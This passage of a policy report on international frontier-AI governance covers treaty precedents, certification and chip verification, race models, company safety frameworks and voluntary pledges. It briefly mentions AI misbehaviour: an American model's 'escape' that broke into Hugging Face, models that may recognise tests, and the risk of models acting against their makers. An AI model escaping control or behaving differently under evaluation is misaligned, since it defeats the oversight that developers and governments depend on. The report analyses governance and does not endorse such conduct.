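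No global treaty on this laboratory work followed. The Cartagena Protocol, which took effect in 2003, mainly governs trade in living modified organisms. The feared epidemic did not occur, and NIH relaxed its guidelines as evidence accumulated. Light rules may have succeeded, or it may have been luck that the technology proved less dangerous than its inventors feared. Public funding gives agencies much less leverage over AI. Withdrawing grants would hardly affect frontier developers, who get their money from investors and customers.

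### How closely the cases resemble AI

| Case | Producers | How visible was the activity? | Was there a substitute? | Was the danger already shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1946 | One state with the bomb | Large plants, secret work | None for the weapon | Yes, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Aviation, 1919 | Many makers and pilots | Very | Trains and ships, but slower | Yes, in the war |
| Ozone, 1987 | A few large chemical firms | Factories and trade easy to count | Yes, though not yet on sale | Partly |
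| Bank capital, 1988 | Large banks in about a dozen countries | To supervisors who saw the accounts | Owners' money in place of debt | Yes, in bank failures |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Mostly publicly funded laboratories | Hardly | Weakened bacteria | No |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | About ten developers in two countries | Data centres visible, their work much less so | None with the same abilities | For hacking, yes; for epidemics, no |

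Regulators can apply a rule more easily when a technology has few producers, as AI still does, but having few producers does not help governments agree on the rule. Of the earlier technologies, nuclear weapons had the fewest producers, yet governments took the longest to agree on rules for them.

AI differs most from the other cases in the availability of substitutes. DuPont could give up one product and sell another, perhaps at a better margin. An AI developer has no harmless alternative to a model that can find flaws in software, because the skill that helps attackers also helps defenders. The developer's previous model is a partial substitute, however. If a check delays a release by one 88-day cycle, customers go without an improvement but keep the service they have. The developer also loses much less if the rule covers its rivals.

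Officials' ability to see what they regulate matters most for a strict rule. Inspectors could read the registration marks on an aircraft and customs officers could stop a shipment of CFCs, but a customer abroad can use a model without anything an official would notice crossing a border. Recombinant DNA research is closer to AI in this respect, and it never got a global laboratory rule.

Evidence of danger may be the most important difference. Every binding global rule in the table followed a visible harm or warning, such as a war, bank failures or the hole in the ozone layer. Governments did not need certainty, since they signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, but they did have an event that voters could understand. The break-ins of 2026 could be such an event for cybersecurity. There has been no such event for engineered pathogens, and in these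 cases only biologists setting limits on their own work agreed on rules without one.

### What five cases can and cannot support

None of the five cases supports delaying all use of a technology until a global rule is in force. The ozone and bank capital cases suggest that national rules can speed up a global one, because companies that face costs at home start to want the same costs for foreign competitors. The aviation case suggests that governments can model their own laws on an agreed text years before enough states ratify it.

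Drafting itself can be quick. The Paris convention took seven months, the Montreal Protocol about nine from the start of formal talks, and the Basel framework eleven from the US and British announcement. Most of the delay came before drafting, when the main powers did not want an agreement, or afterwards, when they were putting it into effect. If Washington and Beijing both wanted a rule, Guterres's target of a framework within a year would be ambitious but not absurd, though these cases give no evidence that a deadline could make them want one.

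Five cases are not enough to estimate how likely a global-first approach is to succeed. Only two of them began with a formal attempt at an international agreement, aviation in 1910 and nuclear energy in 1946, and both attempts failed. Even if these were fair and independent trials, two failures would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 78%. The five cases are also famous, and people tend to remember technologies that ended up with a treaty or a disaster, so an early agreement that quietly prevented trouble would be easy to overlook.

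Cause is hard to establish too. National rules came before global ones for CFCs, but alarm about the ozone layer could have produced both. The United States was also the leading producer or the strongest market in most of these fields, and its allies usually supported the agreements it wanted. Nuclear energy is the closest precedent for a rule that needs the consent of two rival powers. The first proposal there failed, and a binding treaty took almost 24 years.

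## How an international rule could bind companies, and what happens if a state stays out

A treaty on testing frontier models would bind OpenAI or Moonshot only after their governments had passed a law, decided who needs a licence, and arranged inspections and penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives an idea of how long that takes. It is one of the few treaties that send international inspectors into private factories, because many chemicals with ordinary uses can also be used to make weapons.

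| Step | What the United States did about chemical weapons | What a government could do about frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| State's duty | Ratified the treaty in April 1997 | Promise other states that its developers will test models before deployment |
| National law | Passed a statute in October 1998 | Forbid deployment without a licence |
| Licence or declaration | Made companies declare certain chemicals under rules issued in December 1999 | License developers, models or data centres |
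| Inspection | Admitted international inspectors to private plants from 2000 | Check chips, records and tests |
| Penalty | Set fines of up to $25,000 for obstructing an inspection | Fine the developer or withdraw its licence |

Three years passed between ratification and the first inspections of private American plants. If Anthropic kept up its pace of the past year, it would release 12 leading models in that time.

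Congress also weakened the treaty when putting it into law. The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and inspectors may not send samples abroad for analysis. The inspectors cannot fine anyone. They report to the treaty's members, and only the American government can punish a company for what it does on American soil. A $25,000 fine would not deter a frontier developer, so an AI law would need a penalty closer to the FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day.

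### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would inspect governments and leave national regulators to oversee companies. A country would earn a certificate by putting the agreed standards into its law and showing that it can enforce them.

The paper sketches three licences that such a law might require. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and would have to describe the training data and hardware in advance. A company that trains models on a large scale would also need its own licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance. The third licence would be for any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Its operator would have to account for the chips it bought, turn away unlicensed customers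 and report who was training frontier models.

Certified countries would refuse to import AI from a country without a certificate, or goods made with that AI, and could refuse to sell it advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring every country to impose these bans as a condition of its own certificate. Sanctions often fail because each government hopes another will take on the burden of imposing them. Under this condition, sanctions would start by default, and governments would have to cooperate to prevent them. However, fewer countries would agree to join, and the scheme could collapse if a few countries with large markets left.

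The organization would inspect governments rather than companies, mainly to protect secrets. An international inspector inside Google's data centre might learn how Google trains its models and pass that on to a rival country. Under certification, American officials would inspect American companies, and the organization would check that the officials were doing it properly. If a small country could not afford a regulator, it could ask the organization to inspect its companies directly. Some secrets might still leak through the standards, because the people who set a test or a compute threshold need to know what the best developers can do. A state could recommend a standard without explaining it, but then other states would have less reason to accept it.

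A 1989 US law banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm sea turtles unless the US government had certified that the exporting country protected the turtles. Four Asian countries complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its appeal body accepted the law's aim but found that the United States had treated some countries worse than others. The United States changed its procedure, and the appeal body upheld the ban in 2001. A ban on uncertified AI would have a fair chance of surviving a similar challenge if every country could earn a certificate on the same terms.

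Import bans would be much harder to enforce on AI than on shrimp. Nobody can tell by looking at a car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design the brakes, and so many products now involve some AI that banning them all would be close to a general embargo. Governments could more easily ban sales of chips and of the models themselves, but people could still download published weights.

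### Airlines, banks and the European market

Trager and colleagues based their design mostly on aviation, shipping and finance, where large markets already enforce standards set by an international body. The European Union instead uses its market to regulate foreign companies directly.

| | Aviation | Finance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to meet the standard | Governments | Governments | Companies |
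| Who checks | ICAO, plus regulators such as the FAA | The Financial Action Task Force | The European Commission, for general-purpose models |
| What failure costs | Flights to foreign markets | Easy dealings with foreign banks | A fine, or sales in 27 countries |
| Does the home state have to agree? | Yes, by joining ICAO | No | No |

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot punish anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses countries against ICAO's standards and can restrict their airlines' flights to the United States. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's rating, so Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law, and the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

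The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is not based on a treaty. It assesses both a country's laws and how well they work in practice, and it puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output.

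Both systems work best on countries that need foreign markets more than those markets need them. In 2016 the task force gave the United States its lowest mark because it allowed people to hide who owns a company, but never put it on a list. An AI certificate would probably have the same bias, and the country hardest to punish is also home to most of the leading AI developers.

The European approach avoids this problem in part because it does not need the US government's consent. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3% would be about $2 billion.

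A developer can also keep its models out of a market. In July 2024, Meta said it would not offer its upcoming image-reading models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The EU cannot force a company to sell there, and controlling market access gives it little influence over a model that the company uses only in its California offices.

### What inspectors can check

Large training runs are still hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A developer would need about 32,000 of them to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes.

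*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to find such a site. Satellite and infrared images can show the building and its heat. Suppliers' records can show who bought chips and the many other kinds of specialised equipment. Inspectors could visit suspicious sites, and cameras could show whether anyone moves chips out afterwards. Officials could also check for hidden rooms while a new data centre is being built.

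Efficiency gains will make all this harder. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 900 in two years, which is below the 1,000-chip limit in the licence that Trager and colleagues sketched. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites, which the verification paper treats as a challenge for inspections. Tracking each chip from factory to owner and protecting employees who report violations would still help in that case.

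Chip records already have gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The upper part of that range would be enough for several training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a developer did with its chips, which a chip count does not show. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data and settings. An inspector would rerun a randomly chosen stretch of the training and check whether it led from one saved copy to the next. This would be strong evidence, but the inspector would need the training data and code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

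Test results are easier to check. An inspector can repeat a sample of the tests on the developer's premises without the weights leaving. The developer can also compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights, which would change if any of the numbers did. If the fingerprint of the weights on the servers later matches, the deployed model has the same weights as the tested one. An inspector would still have to trust or inspect the machine that reports the fingerprint.

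| Method | What it can show | Does it work now? | Risk to trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supplier records | Who bought chips and equipment | Yes, apart from smuggling | Low |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Yes | Low |
| On-site inspectors | How many chips are there and who controls them | Yes, if the state admits them | Moderate |
| Repeated tests | Whether reported results are accurate | Yes | Moderate, or high if the weights leave |
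| Repeated training | How the developer made the model | Not yet at frontier scale | High |
| Features built into chips | Where a chip is and what it is doing | Location in part, use not yet | Low if the feature is secure |
| Reports from employees | What the company did in private | Yes, with legal protection | Moderate |

Inspectors could eventually use chip features to check whether a company is keeping a rule without seeing the work itself. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that shows which country a chip is in. But both sides would have to trust the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip had a hidden means of tracking or control, which Nvidia denied.

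Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible but that physical access can often replace them. The difficulty is then political, because the states with the most to hide have to admit inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends limiting inspections to the largest clusters and designing them to protect trade secrets. Such inspections would be enough for a treaty about very large training runs, but they would not reveal that a company had started using a finished model internally, which takes far less computing power and leaves no trace outside the building.

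### When it pays to race

Suppose two developers, or two countries, each decide whether to hold a model back until it is safe or to race ahead. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. In the first column of payoffs, a side that races alone gets a powerful system it can control. In the second, it gets a rushed system that may harm its owner too.

| What happens | Payoffs if racing alone is attractive | Payoffs if racing alone is dangerous |
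|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 3, other 0 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

If racing alone is attractive, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises to hold back do not solve it because each side gains by breaking its promise.

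If racing alone is dangerous, a side that is sure the other will hold back prefers to hold back too, because doing so is worth 4 to it and racing is worth 3. It races only if it fears that the other will. If it puts the chance that the other holds back at *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is more than one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. Inspections and frank talks can be enough to prevent a race without any penalty, because neither side wants to cheat.

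Much of the dispute over an AI treaty is about whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A government that thinks its own companies can control whatever they build will believe it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Convincing evidence that a rushed model could escape or act against its makers would move that government towards seeing an assurance game.

#### How likely detection has to be

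In a prisoner's dilemma, a rule needs a penalty to deter cheating. If cheating gains a side 10 and the penalty is 25, the chance of detection must be above 0.4 (10 ÷ 25) for the side to expect a loss from cheating. This assumes that the cheat keeps the 10 even when caught. If inspectors catch the violation early enough to take the gain away too, a chance of about 0.29 (10 ÷ 35) is enough.

Inspectors could quite easily reach a detection probability of 0.4 at sites they know about. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden training run, and an inspector can recognise the run on any chip she examines. She has a 40% chance of finding it if she checks 51 chips at random, and a 95% chance if she checks 299. However, the methods needed to recognise the run are not ready, and sampling declared chips would not find an undeclared cluster.

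The penalty is probably less dependable than detection. If other states impose it only half the time, the chance of detection has to reach 0.8 to deter cheating. If they impose it less than 40% of the time, a state gains by cheating even when detection is certain. Mexico could expect the FAA to act, but it is much less clear who would impose a penalty of 25 on the United States or China.

#### More racers, and what they know

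Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race with more than two teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

This case assumes that skill also ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and that every team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, each team chooses a care level of 1/n, where n is the number of teams. When everyone knows everything, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the runner-up allows, and that lead averages 1/(n + 1).

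| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill | Chance of disaster if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams raise the risk of disaster, as does information about who is ahead, but hostility between teams matters even more. If each of two teams thinks a rival's safe victory is half as good as its own, the chance of disaster falls to zero when they know nothing about either team's skill, and to about 42% when they know both teams' skill.

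These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has a single race with one winner, while real developers release new systems every few months and can learn from one another's accidents. Still, the results suggest that what inspectors disclose matters. Reporting only whether a developer kept the rule gives rivals the assurance they need, but also revealing how good its unreleased system is could make them hurry.

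### "We must pace the frontier"

In "We must pace the frontier", published in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace and said they would put safety ahead of growth. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

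One would expect these statements from companies in an assurance game, which would hold back if they could be sure of the others, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma could easily make them too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned that putting the agreement into practice would be harder, and *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) pointed to other remaining pressures to accelerate. By mid-November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had shelved another model in between, so the companies may have slowed down somewhat, but outsiders do not know how fast they would otherwise have gone.

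#### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the chief executives' statements, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes paid subscribers as the people who could be harmed. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, which could include an agreement to hold back better products.

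Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the customers built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The complaint includes Amodei's statement that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. Amodei's attempt to get permission may therefore be used as evidence against him.

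The customers will have to prove that there was an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs cannot even start such a case by showing only that competitors behaved similarly. They must also present facts that suggest the competitors agreed to do so. Companies can lawfully copy one another's public promises. If the companies did agree, good intentions would be a poor defence. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

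Critics doubt that the companies need an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption for safety talks could let four rivals divide the market or agree on prices in the same meeting. Having a government official in the room and publishing a record would reduce that danger. The Defense Production Act already allows the president to sponsor agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used the act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

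An American waiver would not cover Europe, and Constantin notes that companies have nobody there to ask for one. The EU stopped granting advance exemptions in 2004 and expects companies to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal, though the Commission can give informal guidance, as it did to medicine makers during the pandemic.

A law requiring each developer to pass a test before release would avoid most of the problem. The companies would not have to make agreements with one another, because each would be obeying the law. The law would also bind developers that had never promised to slow down.

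### Washington and Beijing

The US government has not endorsed a slower pace, and its reasoning is that of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

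The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. Their teams discussed AI during trade negotiations in September, and the Chinese account called the exchanges candid and constructive. Xi Jinping then visited Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observe in *Before the first AI crisis*, but the White House announced two steps:

- a channel for AI incidents, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)
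- a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

On 10 November Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Shared methods would still let the two regulators later require the same test result without either having to reveal how its best models scored.

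It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place, as no separate session had been reported by early December. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a regional summit, but news coverage describes this as a conversation between leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This goes further than Biden and Xi's understanding of November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, which may describe the same agreement more loosely.

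The incident channel is also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the two governments have not said publicly who will staff it or what happens after an alert. July's break-in at Hugging Face would be a good test of any threshold. An American model attacked an American company, but a similar escape could easily reach a Chinese server, and Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A warning within the hour could prevent retaliation, but it would also reveal that an American developer had lost control of a model, so American officials would be tempted to wait.

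A channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Routine use of the channel would make such a refusal less likely. The two sides could start by reporting minor incidents and sending regular test messages, so that the first alert about a serious incident goes to people who already know each other.

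### If the United States or China stays out

Certification would put heavy pressure on most countries to join. A small state that refused would lose access to advanced chips and the best models, and it would gain little because it has no frontier developer to protect. If a state offered weak rules to attract developers, those developers could not get chips there or sell what they made.

China would have less to lose from a chip ban if it stayed out, because the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips for other reasons. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A treaty could instead offer to restore some access if China joined. But Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy with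 a licence, as it tries to develop its own. The offer will be worth less as China's chipmakers improve.

They still have a long way to go. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

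This gap weakens the American argument that any delay would give China the lead. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a leader with a large advantage can be careful without losing its lead. If chip supply is China's main constraint, a check that delayed each American release by a few weeks would be unlikely to let China overtake the United States. However, the estimate compares two sites, not two countries, and computing capacity is not the same as ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in July despite the restrictions. A delay of a year would be much riskier than one of a few weeks.

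If the United States stayed out, other countries would have little power to punish it. They could refuse to buy American models, but they would then have to rely on Chinese ones or do without the best. Some could also withhold essential supplies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A ban on selling the machines or the chips to the United States would hurt its developers badly, but Taiwan depends on American military support and the Netherlands is an American ally, so neither is likely to impose one.

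Certification is therefore least able to force the United States and China to join, and those two states host every leading developer. Each would join only if it wanted the other to be bound. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

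## Interim safeguards run by the companies

Until Washington and Beijing agree on a rule, each developer chooses most of the checks on its new frontier models. The main one is the company safety framework, a published plan for dealing with dangerous abilities. Anthropic wrote the first in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since followed. Developers also make joint promises, release some models in stages and let outside evaluators work inside the company.

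### How a safety framework works

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its framework defines a capability threshold, and staff test whether the model comes close to it. If it does, the company has to add safeguards, and someone in authority then decides whether to deploy the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous answers, controls on trusted users exempt from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. A higher threshold covers a model that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would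 need to develop a new weapon.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The August *Risk Report* (2026) presents the company's case as a series of claims, then lists the ways they could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may raise useful objections but is hardly independent.

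Some thresholds are much harder to apply. Anthropic wants to know when AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically, and one of its criteria is a doubling of the rate of progress. If better chips and methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, a doubled rate would make it 81 times more effective, which is two years' progress in one. In July 2026 the company clarified that the criterion isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic argues that such a trend may continue. That argument is reasonable, but under this rule AI could be doing most of the research without meeting the criterion. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the criterion has been met.

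### Three frameworks compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, September 2025 |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
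| What a dangerous model needs | A published case that the benefits justify the risk | Safeguards before release, and during development at the highest level | A safety review before release and before some large internal uses |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| If rivals are careless | May go ahead, but needs approval from the board and trust if this is a major reason | May lower its safeguards on stated conditions | In February 2025 Google wrote that its own adoption might depend on other developers |
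| Who can change it | The board, after consulting the trust | Company leadership | Google |

#### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, whatever other developers did. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with a list of measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and a stricter list it recommends for the whole industry. It reasoned that if one careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace.

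GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about these constraints is better than retaining promises the company would not keep in practice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Both points are fair, but the new reasoning also has a weakness that remains even if the company is honest. If five developers have equally dangerous models, each can argue that withholding its own would change little, and all five models are deployed.

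Two promises to delay remain, both about models that pass the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, and it has not yet done as well. Neither promise applies if the race is close and one rival is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. In those cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause. This arrangement is close to the assurance game, and inspections could supply the evidence that Anthropic says it will often lack.

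Smaller changes weakened some safeguards and strengthened others. In May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it stopped requiring the standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Without such a request, outside review is required only if a model has passed the automated research threshold and the company has cut important information from the public report. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as its newest on 2 December.

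#### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a Critical one also needs them during development. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that the update stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as critical risks. The update also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

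In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out hacking ability at the higher level, Critical, in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI later shelved one Astra model, GPT-6.1, and released another, GPT-6.2, in November. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, had complained that for misuse at the High level it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The same problem arises at the Critical level, where OpenAI decides both what the safeguards should be and whether they are good enough.

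In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, five months after OpenAI had dropped the subject from its own. A model could therefore need a manipulation review at Google but not at OpenAI, although people in the same countries use both companies' models. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

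### Joint promises

Companies could solve part of that problem by all making the same commitments. They have tried this at least four times since 2024, not counting earlier commitments at the White House.

| Undertaking | Companies | Main promise | Deadline | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Set risk thresholds and do not deploy a model that exceeds them | February 2025 | Companies explain how outsiders take part |
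| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Six | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor whom the company hires |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Ten, with six countries | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | None | Depends on when a company thinks testing appropriate |
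| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | At least six took part | Safe, honest and transparent AI under human control | None | None |

In the oldest and strictest text, agreed at a summit in Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. They also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. GovAI counts 12 companies with frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 signatories have not published a comparable one, and the commitments set no penalty. Anthropic also signed, but its current policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, because the company could deploy a high-risk model on the grounds that rivals already pose the same risk.

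The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came out of a meeting between President Trump and company leaders. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. All six are American, whereas the Seoul signatories included China's Zhipu. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal duty.

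webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly the whole text. Companies are to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and make sure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the results and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The auditor's question is whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company that intended very little could pass. The accord sets no common level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, and it does not say whether the public will see the audit.

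It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, they agreed that by the end of December each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January each will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which fits the text better.

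Still, deadlines make it possible to see when a company has broken a commitment. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask Meta or Nvidia who its auditor is. The Paris Call, by contrast, contains no deadlines or common risk limits, and Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not join it, according to The Next Web's report in November.

The Dumfries House Principles are the vaguest of the four. King Charles began the talks at his Scottish estate, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles after discussions with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the document has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement, although LaCasse calls the companies signatories. The foundation did not, however, intend to prescribe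 a system of regulation (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026).

### Staged release and Claude Mythos Preview

A developer that is unsure about a model can release it in stages, for example by giving it to a few users first. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the full one in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Because OpenAI published the weights, it could not have withdrawn any of these versions, whereas a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can end access to a model.

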